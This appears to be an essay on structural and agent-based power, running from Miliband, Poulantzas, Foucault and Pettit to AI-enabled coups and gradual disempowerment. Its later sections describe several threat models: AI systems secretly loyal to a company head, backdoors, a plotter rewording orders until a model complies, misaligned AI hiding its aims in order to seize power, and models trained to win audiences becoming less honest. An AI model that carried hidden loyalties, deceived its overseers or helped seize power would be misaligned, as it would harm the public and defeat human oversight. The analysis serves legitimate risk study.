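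In *The State in Capitalist Society* (1969), Ralph Miliband, a political scientist in Britain, found that most of the people who ran governments, civil services, armies and courts came from prosperous families, had similar schooling and shared the outlook of business owners. Nicos Poulantzas, a Greek theorist working in Paris, replied in a review that their backgrounds were irrelevant. In his view, the state serves capital because of its position in a capitalist economy, and the presence of capitalists in government is an effect of this and not the cause.

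Miliband therefore gathered evidence about careers, family ties and contacts, while Poulantzas pointed to states that served capital even though capitalists did not run them. In Bismarck's Germany, for example, landowners held high office while industry prospered. According to Viewpoint Magazine, Poulantzas also drew on Marx's idea of Bonapartism, rule by a strongman who claims to stand above the classes, as Napoleon III did in France. In the substitution test, Poulantzas expected new officials to change little while the economy stayed the same, whereas Miliband expected them to change something important.

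In *The Capitalist State*, Miliband welcomed the criticism but thought it went too far. He argued that if structures wholly determined what officials do, it would make no difference whether constitutional politicians or fascists ruled. As a Jewish refugee from the Nazi invasion of Belgium, he had personal reasons to care about that difference. He thought people who expect the election of a social democratic government to transform the state make the opposite mistake. He called both views "deviations" and "dangerous" (quoted in Social Theory Applied, 2017).

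Fascism is a strong example for Miliband if the question is how people live under the state, but fascist and constitutional governments may look alike if the question is only whether private ownership survives. It is hard to say what would refute Poulantzas's theory, because he allowed the state a "relative autonomy" to act against particular capitalists for the good of the system, so even a law that employers hate can count as serving capital. Miliband's evidence has a gap too, since a minister who went to school with bankers might have made the same decisions with a different background.

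In *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule* (1977), the American sociologist Fred Block proposed a testable mechanism. Governments need tax revenue and high employment, and both depend on private investment. Owners who expect lower profits invest less, each for their own reasons, and the resulting slump reduces support for the government. Officials who foresee this avoid policies that would frighten investors, even if no owner lobbies them. If Block is right, a government that depends less on private investment, as in a major war, should be freer to act against the owners' wishes.

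Even then, it is unclear whether the owners have power. The political scientist Keith Dowding uses the term "systematic luck" for the position of people who benefit from a social structure without doing anything. One could reply that owners do have power, since officials defer to them because of what they could do. But a single owner usually cannot cause a slump by holding back an investment, just as a single family cannot rescue a city's budget by staying.

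### Foucault's practices and Strange's frameworks

The French philosopher Michel Foucault held that power exists only where people exercise it, through practices such as inspection, examination and record-keeping. Each practice has aims, but the overall result may be one that nobody chose, and he advised against looking for a headquarters that directs it. His best-known example, in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), is the Panopticon, a prison that Jeremy Bentham designed in the eighteenth century. Inmates in a ring of cells cannot see whether anyone in the central tower is watching, so they behave as though someone always is. Foucault remarked that almost anyone could take the inspector's place.

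The example still depends partly on agents. Somebody has to pay for the building, and inmates who learned that no one would ever punish them would soon stop behaving. Hayward and Lukes also object that Foucault's followers have not yet explained coherently on what grounds anyone should criticise one power relation more than another. Schools and prisons both inspect people, examine them and keep records, so telling a good practice from a bad one requires some further standard, such as whether the people under inspection have a say in the rules.

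Susan Strange, a British scholar of the world economy, kept closer to identifiable holders of power. In *States and Markets* (1988) she distinguished relational power, which gets others to do what they would not otherwise do, from structural power, which shapes the framework in which others have to choose. For example, the American central bank, the Federal Reserve, had structural power over Mexico without giving it any orders. From 1979 the bank raised interest rates sharply to bring down inflation at home. Mexico had borrowed heavily in dollars at rates that followed American ones, so its payments soared, and in August 1982 it announced that it could not pay on schedule.

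Lukes can accept this as power because the Federal Reserve could have acted otherwise, and its officials could foresee that dollar debts would cost more, whether or not they had Mexico in mind. Foucault's practices are harder for him to accept as power because if an examiner or inspector refuses to take part, someone else will usually do the work.

### Whether norms and markets dominate

Philosophers have had a parallel dispute about domination, the kind of power a master has over a slave. The most influential account comes from Philip Pettit, who works in a republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with a person by removing one of her options, replacing it with a worse one by attaching a penalty, or misrepresenting it. He defines domination as the power to interfere more or less at will, even if the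 holder never does so. An employee whose boss could fire her for her political opinions speaks only with his permission, however tolerant he is. So Pettit, like Skinner, looks to laws and other outside checks for protection rather than to a master's kindness.

Pettit insists, however, that domination requires an agent who is aware of having the power, though that agent can be a group, such as a town council. His critic Niko Kolodny objects that if groups count, domination is inescapable, since strangers could in principle combine against anyone. Pettit answers that a group dominates people only if it already exists as an agent and can interfere with them, so strangers who merely could form such a group do not dominate anyone. In his example, hostile racists who fill a café dominate a person who walks in if each of them knows that the others would back him up in taunting the person or ordering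 them to leave.

In the housing case, a suburban council that can discriminate against some group of residents is an agent and dominates them. Homeowners across the region who share an interest but do not count on one another's support are not an agent, so on Pettit's account they do not dominate anyone.

His critics think this leaves out too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes several of their arguments. Alex Gourevitch draws on nineteenth-century American labour activists, who argued that workers have to take a boss because a few people own the land and tools. A worker may be able to avoid any particular employer, but not all of them. William Clare Roberts reads Marx as saying that markets dominate too, because producers who don't pursue the highest profit lose out to those who do. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan see unequal standing as central.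 A woman in a patriarchal society may avoid every man who could control her and still live under norms that give her no voice in what she must do.

Pettit's supporters reply that structures make domination possible but do not themselves dominate. Hasan calls this the facilitation view. It fits the worker's case once she has a boss, but less well before then, when its supporters can say only that she is likely to be dominated later. If every way of earning a living leads to domination, she already lacks an important freedom.

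The argument about markets is weaker. A manufacturer who cannot ignore prices has lost some options, but nobody can order him to do one thing today and another tomorrow. Competition between employers may also protect workers, who can leave a bad boss more easily if others are hiring. Saying that the market dominates everyone in it stretches "dominates" to cover most of the unwelcome effects of other people's choices.

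In *The Capitalist Cage*, Vrousalis takes a middle position. His account still includes a dominator and a dominated party, but adds the roles and norms that uphold the relation between them. He argues that capitalists can hold power collectively without acting together, a possibility that Pettit's account of the region's homeowners rules out.

In *A conversation on power and republicanism*, Haugaard and Pettit agree that many inequalities are unintended effects of what people do, that these effects matter morally, and that some arrangements, including private property, look so natural that they seem hard to contest. Pettit's standard is the "eyeball test", which asks whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. He can condemn a structure for leaving people unable to do this without calling the structure itself a dominator.

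Lukes also came to think that Pettit focused too narrowly on what dominators intend. Pettit had written that a bank that refuses a loan under ordinary banking standards acts like a force of nature. Lukes thought this example showed what the theory misses, because powerful people often act by routine, without considering those they affect. He suggested looking at the interests of the powerful instead of their intentions.

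### Innstetten's duel

In the same discussion, Lukes took up an example from Theodor Fontane's novel *Effi Briest* (1895) that the philosopher Lea Ypi had used in a lecture. Innstetten, a Prussian official, finds letters showing that his wife Effi had an affair more than six years earlier. He still loves her and does not want revenge, but he kills her former lover in a duel and sends her away. Begemann, in *»Ein Spukhaus ist nie was Gewöhnliches ...«*, quotes Innstetten's excuse that a vague social "something" tyrannises people. Pettit's example of a dominating husband is Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, who dotes on his wife Nora. Innstetten is just as devoted, but in Ypi's reading the norm that requires him to punish infidelity dominates him too.

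Ypi (2020), in *On Dominated Dominators*, concluded that structural domination is the primary wrong and that even the most hideous things one person does to another are wrong because of it. The novel supports only part of this. Innstetten has reason to fear for his reputation, but he adds to the pressure himself by telling a colleague about the affair and then arguing that he has to fight because someone else knows. If he had burned the letters, society would have had nothing to punish. The norm also treats husband and wife very differently. He keeps his career, while she loses her home and her daughter because of what he decides.

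### Whether "the system did it" is an excuse

Lukes worries that powerful people will make the same excuse as Innstetten. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Pentagon officials hesitated to send combat troops, saying that the Constitution made state and local officials the first to respond. One of them, Paul McHale, granted that the army could physically have moved troops in without the governor's consent, but thought it would have been wrong. Other politicians blamed "the system". Lukes contrasts them with Warren Evans, a Michigan sheriff who ignored his own governor's plea to wait for a formal request before sending supplies and rescuers. Lukes holds that whether someone could have acted otherwise is a matter of judgement on which people will disagree.

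The sheriff is a weak comparison, because sending food and rescuers raises fewer legal doubts than sending soldiers. President Eisenhower's decision to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, in 1957 to protect black schoolchildren, against the governor's wishes, is a closer one. He was enforcing a court order, so the precedent is not exact, but it shows that the Constitution was not an absolute barrier.

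Hayward accepts that talk of structures can help people to evade blame, so she separates moral from political responsibility. People are morally responsible when they are at fault. Political responsibility, an idea she takes from the philosopher Iris Marion Young, falls on everyone whose actions help to produce an unjust outcome, even if they have done nothing wrong and nobody can trace their particular contribution. They have a duty to try to understand the structure and to join others in changing it. The family that moves to the suburbs shares a duty to help change the rules that keep renters out, though it is not to blame in the way that a landlord who discriminates is.

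Under this distinction, saying "the system did it" may reduce blame, but it cannot remove political responsibility, which comes from taking part in the system.

Lukes applies political responsibility chiefly to office-holders, who must answer for problems they may not have caused. President Bush said after Katrina that he was responsible "for the problem, and for the solution", and Lukes thought very little came of it. A duty shared by millions is even harder to enforce, because each person can wait for others to act and they cannot all be voted out.

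Young responded that people with more power and privilege within a structure have a greater duty to change it. This makes the duty easier to assign, but someone still has to find out who has that power, as Lukes wanted. Steinbeck's driver is right that refusing would not save the farmer's house, and he would lose his job for it. The bank's directors are under pressure to show a profit, but they could give the tenants more time and would probably lose much less than the driver would by refusing.

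## How a small group could seize power with AI

Steinbeck's driver could not save the farmer's house by refusing, because another man would have taken his place. People plotting to seize a state have more to fear from a refusal, because they cannot recruit replacements openly and anyone they approach may report them. Rulers already in office have a milder version of the same problem, since they need soldiers, officials and a workforce to tax.

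Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, details how AI could end this dependence. One of its examples of refusal is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the two most senior officials in the American Justice Department left their posts rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The third in line carried out the order, but the departures caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within a year. A refusal can matter even when someone else carries out the order, because it shows other people that something is wrong.

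### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed. He also spent 300 hours talking to people who had taken part in coup attempts in Ghana. According to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, he saw coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do what the others are doing and so acts on a guess about what the others will do. He rejected earlier accounts of a coup as a battle, won by the stronger side, or as a kind of election, won by the more popular side.

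Soldiers choosing a side in a coup don't want to shoot one another. In an interview reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh said their main concern is to avoid a civil war. The safest way to do that is to join whichever side everyone else is about to join.

A simple model with invented figures shows how far expectations about who will win can lead people to act against their own preferences. Suppose an officer loses 100 if he ends up on the losing side, and gains *v* from standing by the government, whoever wins, because he believes in it. He thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Backing the plotters then has an expected value of −100 × (1 − *p*) for him, and backing the government has an expected value of *v* − 100 × *p*. He joins the plotters if *p* is greater than 0.5 + *v*/200. An officer with a *v* of 20 prefers the government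 but will desert it if he thinks the coup has more than a 60% chance of success. If *v* is 100 or more, he will stay with the government however likely he thinks the coup is to succeed.

Plotters therefore try to make victory look certain before they have won it. They seize the main radio station and announce that the army is behind them. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. In an interview on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson described another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call the senior commanders together, tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, and wait. Each commander who stays silent makes it harder for the next one to object.

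The side with more guns can also lose because of what people believe. The men who tried to depose the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 had far more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters in Moscow. But *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) recounts how Yeltsin's side spread word that soldiers were deserting the plotters in large numbers. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

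Singh went further and claimed that public opinion has no effect on whether a coup succeeds. In a 2014 post for Good Authority, he reported that coups were no less likely to succeed against democracies or governments with growing economies than against others. This evidence is indirect because most of these countries lacked opinion polls, and growth and elections are poor substitutes for them.

Orbach, a military historian, thinks Singh underrates belief in a cause. Seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana, and his data leave out the coups of the 1930s and 1940s. In February 1936, junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom the army regarded as divine, ordered his generals to suppress the uprising, and support collapsed. In the model's terms, his order raised *v*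 above 100 for almost everyone. Orbach also points to Turkey in 2016, where the plotters took a major television station, as Singh would have advised. But President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, and angry crowds surrounded the tanks.

### A hundred accomplices or five

AI could reduce the number of people a plot to seize power needs. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each independently refuses with probability 5%. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If machines that always obey replace 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all comply is 0.95^5, or about 77%, which is about 130 times higher.

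This calculation is too simple, because people watch one another and so do not refuse independently. At the opposite extreme, everyone responds to the same signal. With probability 95% they all believe that the coup has won, and comply. Otherwise they all refuse. Each person still refuses with probability 5%, but the chance that everyone complies is now 95%, whether the plot needs a hundred people or five, so replacing some of the people with machines would not improve the plotter's chances.

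In real plots, people probably choose independently at first and influence each other more later. While the plot is secret, the conspirators approach people separately, and each person has to decide without knowing what the others will do. One informer can end the plot. After the announcement, people's choices move together. The simple sum is therefore a better guide to the secret stage, which is when machines would help a plotter most.

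Plotters also do not need everyone to take part. Forethought cites coups by 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) and ten in Ghana that succeeded because the rest of the army did not intervene. Refusing to take part did not hinder those plotters unless the person who refused also tried to stop them.

AI systems may act even less independently of one another than soldiers do. A thousand copies of one model that receive the same order will probably react alike, so the plotter faces something closer to one chance of refusal than a thousand. If the developers have successfully trained the model to refuse illegal orders, all thousand copies will refuse, leaving the plotter no waverers to win over. But a plotter who can experiment in private may keep rewording the order until the model accepts it, whereas repeatedly approaching a colonel could expose the plot.

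### An AI workforce that answers to one person

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is a workforce of AI systems that openly obeys the leader of an institution, such as a president, a general or the head of an AI company. AI must first become good enough to do the work of the people who might refuse orders, including soldiers, and the institution must deploy it in a form that follows one person's orders even when they break the law.

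This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of the paper's scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out his illegal orders in some situations. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that current American law might allow the military to program robots simply to obey the president.

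Writing a better rule is difficult. Leaders have real authority, and in a constitutional crisis the president, the courts and the legislature may all claim that the law is on their side. AI systems may also have less information than a human officer about recent events, which makes them easier to deceive. A commander might use a powerful AI adviser to search for a legal loophole that no officer would take seriously but that the AI systems would accept.

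This route fails if the systems reliably refuse unlawful orders, or if enough force remains with people or other machines that would intervene. A plotter may need only a small loyal force. Davidson argued that 10% could suffice if the other 90% are designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Machines that do nothing out of caution when they are unsure of the law would therefore help a determined minority. Loyal machines would also raise *p*, the remaining human officers' estimate of the coup's chances, because the officers can see that part of the army is certain to back the plotter.

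A leader may have selfish reasons not to want a robot army that is loyal to whoever holds the office, since a president who loses an election would hand that army to an opponent. This gives a president reason for restraint only if they expect to leave office.

The danger comes from the leader and the conditions together, as it did at the invented company C. A ruthless president would probably fail if his human army respected the constitution, and a scrupulous one would not try to seize power even with an obedient robot army. Forethought adds that some leaders might think of seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, the robots would help make the president ruthless.

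### Loyalties that nobody else knows about

Opponents can object to an AI's open loyalty, but they wouldn't know to object to a secret one. Forethought considers the heads of AI companies and projects most likely to plant a secret loyalty, although a senior employee, a government official or a foreign state might also manage it.

The head of an AI company could replace its researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the one after it in the same way. Meanwhile, the company's models would pass their safety tests, and governments and defence contractors would use them to design and run military systems. The secret loyalty might be years old by the time an army inspected what it was buying. He could then order the military systems to seize power for him.

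A small group could seize power this way only if AI does nearly all the work of AI development, because otherwise human researchers would notice. The company also needs a technical lead large enough that no outsider has the skill to check its models. Finally, the army must depend on those models.

A secret loyalty would be hard to build into an AI system. Engineers can already plant a backdoor, which makes a model take a fixed action when it meets a fixed trigger. But a secretly loyal system would have to work out what would help its master, and what would expose him, in situations its makers never foresaw. According to *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), developers could train AI to deceive, but the deception was basic, easy to discover and laborious to produce. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that outside testers mostly missed a loyalty planted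 in small research models, whereas checks of the training data caught it. However, a company head plotting to seize power may be able to decide who sees that data.

Another weakness is that each generation of models must pass the loyalty on to the next. If each has a 90% chance of passing it on intact (an invented figure), the loyalty has about a 59% chance of surviving five generations. As with the accomplices, the failures may not be independent, since a method that works once may keep working. But a failed attempt could leave traces in stored models and training records, where investigators might find them years later.

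### Capabilities that few others have

A small group could also gain power by having far better AI than anyone else, which it would use to design weapons, break into computers or plan political strategy. Company executives and senior officials are again the most likely people to do this. Unlike open or secret loyalty, this advantage does not depend on an army or government having adopted AI.

The group needs a large lead over other organisations and tight control inside its own. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall, because the cost of developing a frontier model rises about 2.5-fold a year and governments may merge projects for security. Once AI can do AI research, a short lead might also become a long one. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, within four months of fully automating AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years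 at recent rates. Leading companies are now a few months apart, but their models could then differ as much as GPT-2, whose text was often barely coherent, and the first ChatGPT.

Davidson himself estimates that such a seizure of power is less likely than not, and some trends work against it. The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, so latecomers can catch up cheaply. Davidson and his co-authors also cite data showing that the most expensive models came from four groups before 2020 and from more than twenty afterwards. Spies may steal models too. Davidson and his co-authors think these trends are weaker than the ones towards concentration, but that is a judgement about a market that changes quickly.

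At an AI company, many employees can currently use the best models. That could change if the company restricts its most dangerous systems for safety or replaces its researchers with AI. The head of the company might still demand unmonitored access, and few people would be able to refuse. An AI system can work all 8,760 hours of the year, while an average American worker does about 1,800, so a million copies under that person's control would supply the hours of nearly five million people.

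The paper acknowledges that the advantage disappears if others have comparable AI, and that it is unclear how much better than people AI will be at persuasion and political strategy. A very clever adviser might not help a politician much if most voters already dislike them.

The three risk factors can work together. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the American government merges all leading AI development into one project and gives a Dr Reeves broad authority over it. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that openly obey him, and uses them to make every later system secretly loyal to him. By then no outside organisation has the expertise to detect this secret loyalty. The army acquires many of his machines, and when the president moves towards war, the machines surround the White House.

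### Taking the army, building one, or never leaving office

These advantages could help a small group to seize power in several ways, which differ in how much they demand of the technology.

A military coup uses forces that the state already has. The AI-enabled coups described here all require an army that has replaced many of its soldiers with autonomous machines. The plotter might be the head of state, whose orders the machines follow, or an AI developer who secretly controls them. Someone with greatly superior hacking skills could also disable some military systems and take over others. Hacking enough of them at once would be more plausible if one company's AI had designed most of them in a hurry, because they might then share the same flaws.

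A plotter could instead build a private force. Raising an army has always taken many people and a long time, so governments notice. Forethought argues that AI could design the weapons and robots could make them, with no workers to inform the police. In its scenario, the government tries to break up a company that already runs a vast industrial base, and the company orders its robots to produce swarms of tiny drones. This route is the most demanding because it requires automated factories as well as automated research. Factories also need land, power and materials, which are much harder to hide from a government than a change to a model.

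In the third route, an elected leader erodes democratic checks by filling the courts with allies, changing the electoral rules and weakening the legislature, often legally. Eventually nobody can remove the leader, though people may disagree about when that happened. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which went from a long-standing democracy to authoritarian rule without a military coup.

A leader who gradually erodes democracy needs officials, judges and party members to cooperate for years, and has to keep offering them a cause they can believe in. AI could give the leader better legal and political advice than the opposition has, and replace officials who would balk at spying on journalists. Neither use requires robot soldiers. But gradual erosion also gives opponents time to respond. In Poland, which Forethought lists among the relatively mature democracies that have slid backwards,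 voters removed the governing party in 2023.

In rich democracies, the historical record also gives more reason to worry about democratic erosion than about military coups. Forethought counts over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 but notes that they were rare in mature democracies. Singh found that democracies as a whole were no less likely than other countries to experience coup attempts. Both can be right, since Singh's category includes many poor and new democracies. But if long-established democracies are safer because their soldiers expect one another to obey the law, replacing those soldiers with machines would remove that safeguard unless someone built an equivalent into the machines.

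### Grok in May 2025

In at least one small case, someone has changed the behaviour of a widely used AI system without permission. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. It said the change had bypassed its review process and broken its policies, and promised tighter checks.

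We can learn very little from the incident about seizing a state. Nobody gained power over anyone, and the answers were so out of place that users noticed them almost at once and the company reversed the change. A system prompt is ordinary text that staff with access can read, whereas a trained loyalty would be spread through the numbers that make up the model.

The xAI incident illustrates how few people it may take to change an AI's output. A newspaper owner who wanted every reporter to work the same claim into every article would have to persuade or dismiss many of them, and some would tell a rival paper. According to xAI, one edit reached the public before the people responsible for reviewing it had done so.

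### Rivals, untrustworthy AI and assumed capabilities

One objection is that other companies and governments would react. Outsiders have undone coups. In 2014 the prime minister of Lesotho fled to South Africa, saying that the army had overthrown him, and soon returned with an escort of South African police. As Singh wrote for Good Authority, the coup failed because South Africa intervened, regardless of public opinion in Lesotho.

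Forethought replies that the reaction may come too late, because competition lawsuits take years and a company can hide its size behind subsidiaries and allies. This is a good answer when the threat looks like ordinary business growth, but a weaker one once officials believe that the company is building an army, because they can then send in the police or cut off its electricity. A company's plot therefore depends on keeping officials unsure of what it is doing. Officials also struggle to coordinate, since nobody wants to be the first to accuse the country's most valuable company of treason.

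The objection is weakest when the plotter is the head of state, who commands the police and can describe the preparations as national security work. Resistance would then have to come from courts, legislators, officials or foreign governments. Lesotho was lucky to have a much stronger neighbour that wanted its government restored, but the country that leads in AI may not have one.

A second objection is that plotters would have to trust their AI. If developers cannot reliably make AI pursue the goals they intend, a system built to serve one person might stop serving him once it no longer needed him. Forethought replies that misalignment would make a coup less likely only if the plotter could detect it. A system that hid its real aims might help him seize power and then take it from him. Misalignment therefore would not make everyone else safe, but this reply doesn't show that plotters would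 risk relying on AI that might be misaligned.

People plotting to seize power with AI may have more reason to hesitate than other users of AI. A company can test a customer-service model on thousands of ordinary conversations, but a plotter cannot fully rehearse the day when he needs the system to betray everyone else. He could ask another AI to judge whether the first was loyal, but then he would have to trust the second. A cautious person might decide that staying rich and powerful under the existing laws was the better choice. These doubts would be less likely to deter reckless or desperate people, whom others have most reason to fear.

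Sceptics can also object that the argument takes for granted that AI will become capable enough. Forethought considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, and acknowledged in April 2025 that these were far beyond the AI of the time. The case for expecting them soon rests partly on work such as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computing power used to train leading models had grown about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods had multiplied its effect, so the total thinking done by AI was growing more than 500 times as fast as the total done by people.

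These are extrapolations from uncertain figures. The paper's 90% confidence interval for the growth in training compute in 2022–24 runs from 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold a year. The paper also expects slower progress where research depends on expensive or lengthy experiments, which would include much of the work on new weapons. However much thinking AI does, robots still have to be built, and armies may take years to adopt machines that already exist.

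Such doubts should lower confidence in the three routes by different amounts. A private robot army needs almost everything on the list, including automated factories. A military coup needs autonomous forces that are already deployed. An elected leader who wants to weaken the courts needs much less, perhaps only a better adviser than the opposition's and software to do the work of officials who resign.

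## How people could lose power without anyone taking it

Most governments that replace officials with software will do it because the software is cheaper or faster, not to gain control of the courts, and companies will replace staff for the same reasons. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that enough decisions like these could leave people with almost no influence over the societies they live in, without anyone intending it. This is the emergent case on the AI side of Hadshar's grid. One co-author, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in August 2025 that people could lose control of the future even if every AI system faithfully served its operator.

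### Why institutions need people

Some of people's influence over institutions is explicit, as when they vote, sue, complain or shop elsewhere. The rest exists because institutions cannot run without them. Companies need workers and customers, newspapers need readers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. An employer who treats staff badly may lose them even in a country without elections or trade unions.

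Kulveit and colleagues worry most about this second kind of influence. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Competition pushes institutions to use AI wherever it does a job better or more cheaply than a person. Each replacement gives an institution a little less need for people and so a little less reason to serve them. Skinner's countercontrol has the same weakness, since strikes and emigration hurt only a ruler who needs the people who strike or leave.

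Work gives people influence over companies because they can resign and because companies compete for the wages they spend. Earlier machines took over some tasks but created others that only people could do. AI may be different, because it could eventually do the new tasks as well. A company can also copy a trained system quickly, whereas a new worker takes around twenty years to raise and educate. If parents and governments come to expect little return from education, they may spend less on it, which would make people even less able to compete with AI. If wages become a smaller share of total income, people's purchases will make up less of total demand, and companies will have more reason to produce what other companies' machines need, such as chips and electricity.

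People could grow richer while losing power. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss relative if people's share of economic power shrinks but they still live well, and absolute if they can no longer afford necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes absolute loss, in which people lose their jobs and then cannot afford to survive. Relative loss would do less harm but might be harder to resist, because comfortable people have less reason to protest.

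Culture has also depended on people to create ideas and customs, pass them on and pay attention to them. This limits how harmful a custom can become. The Shakers, an American Christian sect, required all members to be celibate, and their numbers fell from several thousand in the nineteenth century to a handful today. The limit weakens if AI systems write much of what people read, choose who sees it and produce a growing amount of text for other AI systems, because ideas could then spread without healthy people to pass them on. Ideas might also spread too fast for people to learn what to distrust.

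The cultural part of the argument depends on the economic part. As long as people have money to spend, someone will pay for their attention, and much of culture will have to appeal to them. However, what appeals to people is not always good for them.

The state needs people's money and their cooperation. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages and on what wage earners buy. A policy that makes ordinary people 10% poorer would then cost it about 8% of its revenue. If AI companies came to supply most of the revenue and ordinary people only 10%, the same policy would cost it about 1%. These figures are invented, but they show how the economic motive that 80,000 Hours described could fade without any change in the law. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and a government that replaced them with machines only to save money would remove that safeguard too.

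If only one of these three areas changed, people could use the other two to correct it. For example, voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, or consumers could insist on human work. Kulveit and colleagues think such corrections may fail because pressure in one area spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising. A government that depends on those companies' taxes will hesitate to restrain them, and citizens who get their news and advice from AI may find it harder to organise against it. This step has the least direct evidence of any in the argument, because the links can also work in people's favour. Mass unemployment, for instance, would anger voters long before it stopped them from voting.

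### Structural risk, bad measures and processes that outlast people

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe supplied some of the vocabulary for this argument in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). People usually sorted the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories drew attention to the last cause in a chain, such as a faulty system or a malicious user. They added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, or when that situation pushes people to use the technology dangerously. For example, AI might make it easier to find submarines that carry nuclear weapons. Each nuclear power would then fear losing its means of retaliation, and a crisis between them would become more dangerous even if no system failed and nobody misused one.

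Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how this could happen in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing measurable goals, but many things people care about are hard to measure. A police force that uses AI to reduce reported crime and make citizens feel safe may at first prevent crime, but later find it easier to hide its failures and discourage complaints. If companies, governments and investors all get better at pursuing such measures, the figures can keep improving while people lose the ability to steer society.

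Only the first half of Christiano's essay describes people losing power without anyone taking it. In the second half, some AI systems acquire a tendency to seek influence and take power when they eventually stop cooperating, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, went furthest in separating the outcome from the people involved. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) describes "robust agent-agnostic processes", which resume if someone interrupts them and lead to much the same result whichever people or machines carry them out. Replacing a person, as in the substitution test, would therefore hardly affect the outcome. Critch's main example is a "production web" of companies that automate their management and trade mostly with one another. They grow too fast and become too complicated for regulators or their own boards to follow what they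 do, and they eventually use up things that people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water.

Critch told several versions of the story, in which different parts of the companies automate first, and gave them all the same ending. These versions make the idea of robustness clear, but they cannot show that real economies would end up in the same place whichever part automated first, because Critch chose the endings.

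### Selection without a change of character

Competition can change how an industry behaves even if nobody in it behaves differently. Suppose half of an industry consists of cautious firms, which test every product thoroughly, and the other half of incautious ones. Testing takes time and money, so each year the cautious firms shrink by 20% relative to the others. After *t* years their share of the industry is 0.8^*t* / (1 + 0.8^*t*), which falls from 50% to about 44% after one year, 25% after five and 10% after ten.

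The cautious firms may not notice that their share of the industry is falling, because the fall appears only in figures for the whole industry. If the incautious firms grow by 50% a year, the cautious ones grow by 20%, because 1.2 is 80% of 1.5. After ten years a cautious firm is about six times its original size, and its managers can honestly report a decade of success.

Replacing one leader changes little here. An incautious firm that appoints a cautious head starts to fall behind and lose customers to its rivals. If all the incautious firms appointed cautious heads at once, none would gain by skipping tests, at least until a new firm entered the market. A law requiring every firm to test would have the same effect and also bind the new firm.

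This result depends on the size of the penalty for caution. If it were 2% a year instead of 20%, cautious firms would still hold 45% of the industry after ten years, and if customers paid extra for safety, their share would grow. The logic of selection is sound, but we need evidence about a particular market to know how fast selection works there and whether it favors cautious firms.

### Models trained to win audiences

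In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether language models become less honest when developers train them to please an audience. Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, is now a nickname for competition that makes people give up things they value.

The experiment used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which anyone can download and modify. The models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities, all played by the larger model GPT-4o-mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the versions the majority chose. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict what the readers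 thought of each text. The trained models then competed against the originals on 1,024 new items for each task, and GPT-4o checked for false or harmful content.

Training usually made the models win more often and become less honest. After the second kind of training, Qwen's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's campaign statements won 54.9% of the time, and disinformation in them rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. GPT-4o detected more harmful content in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5% even though readers liked the posts better.

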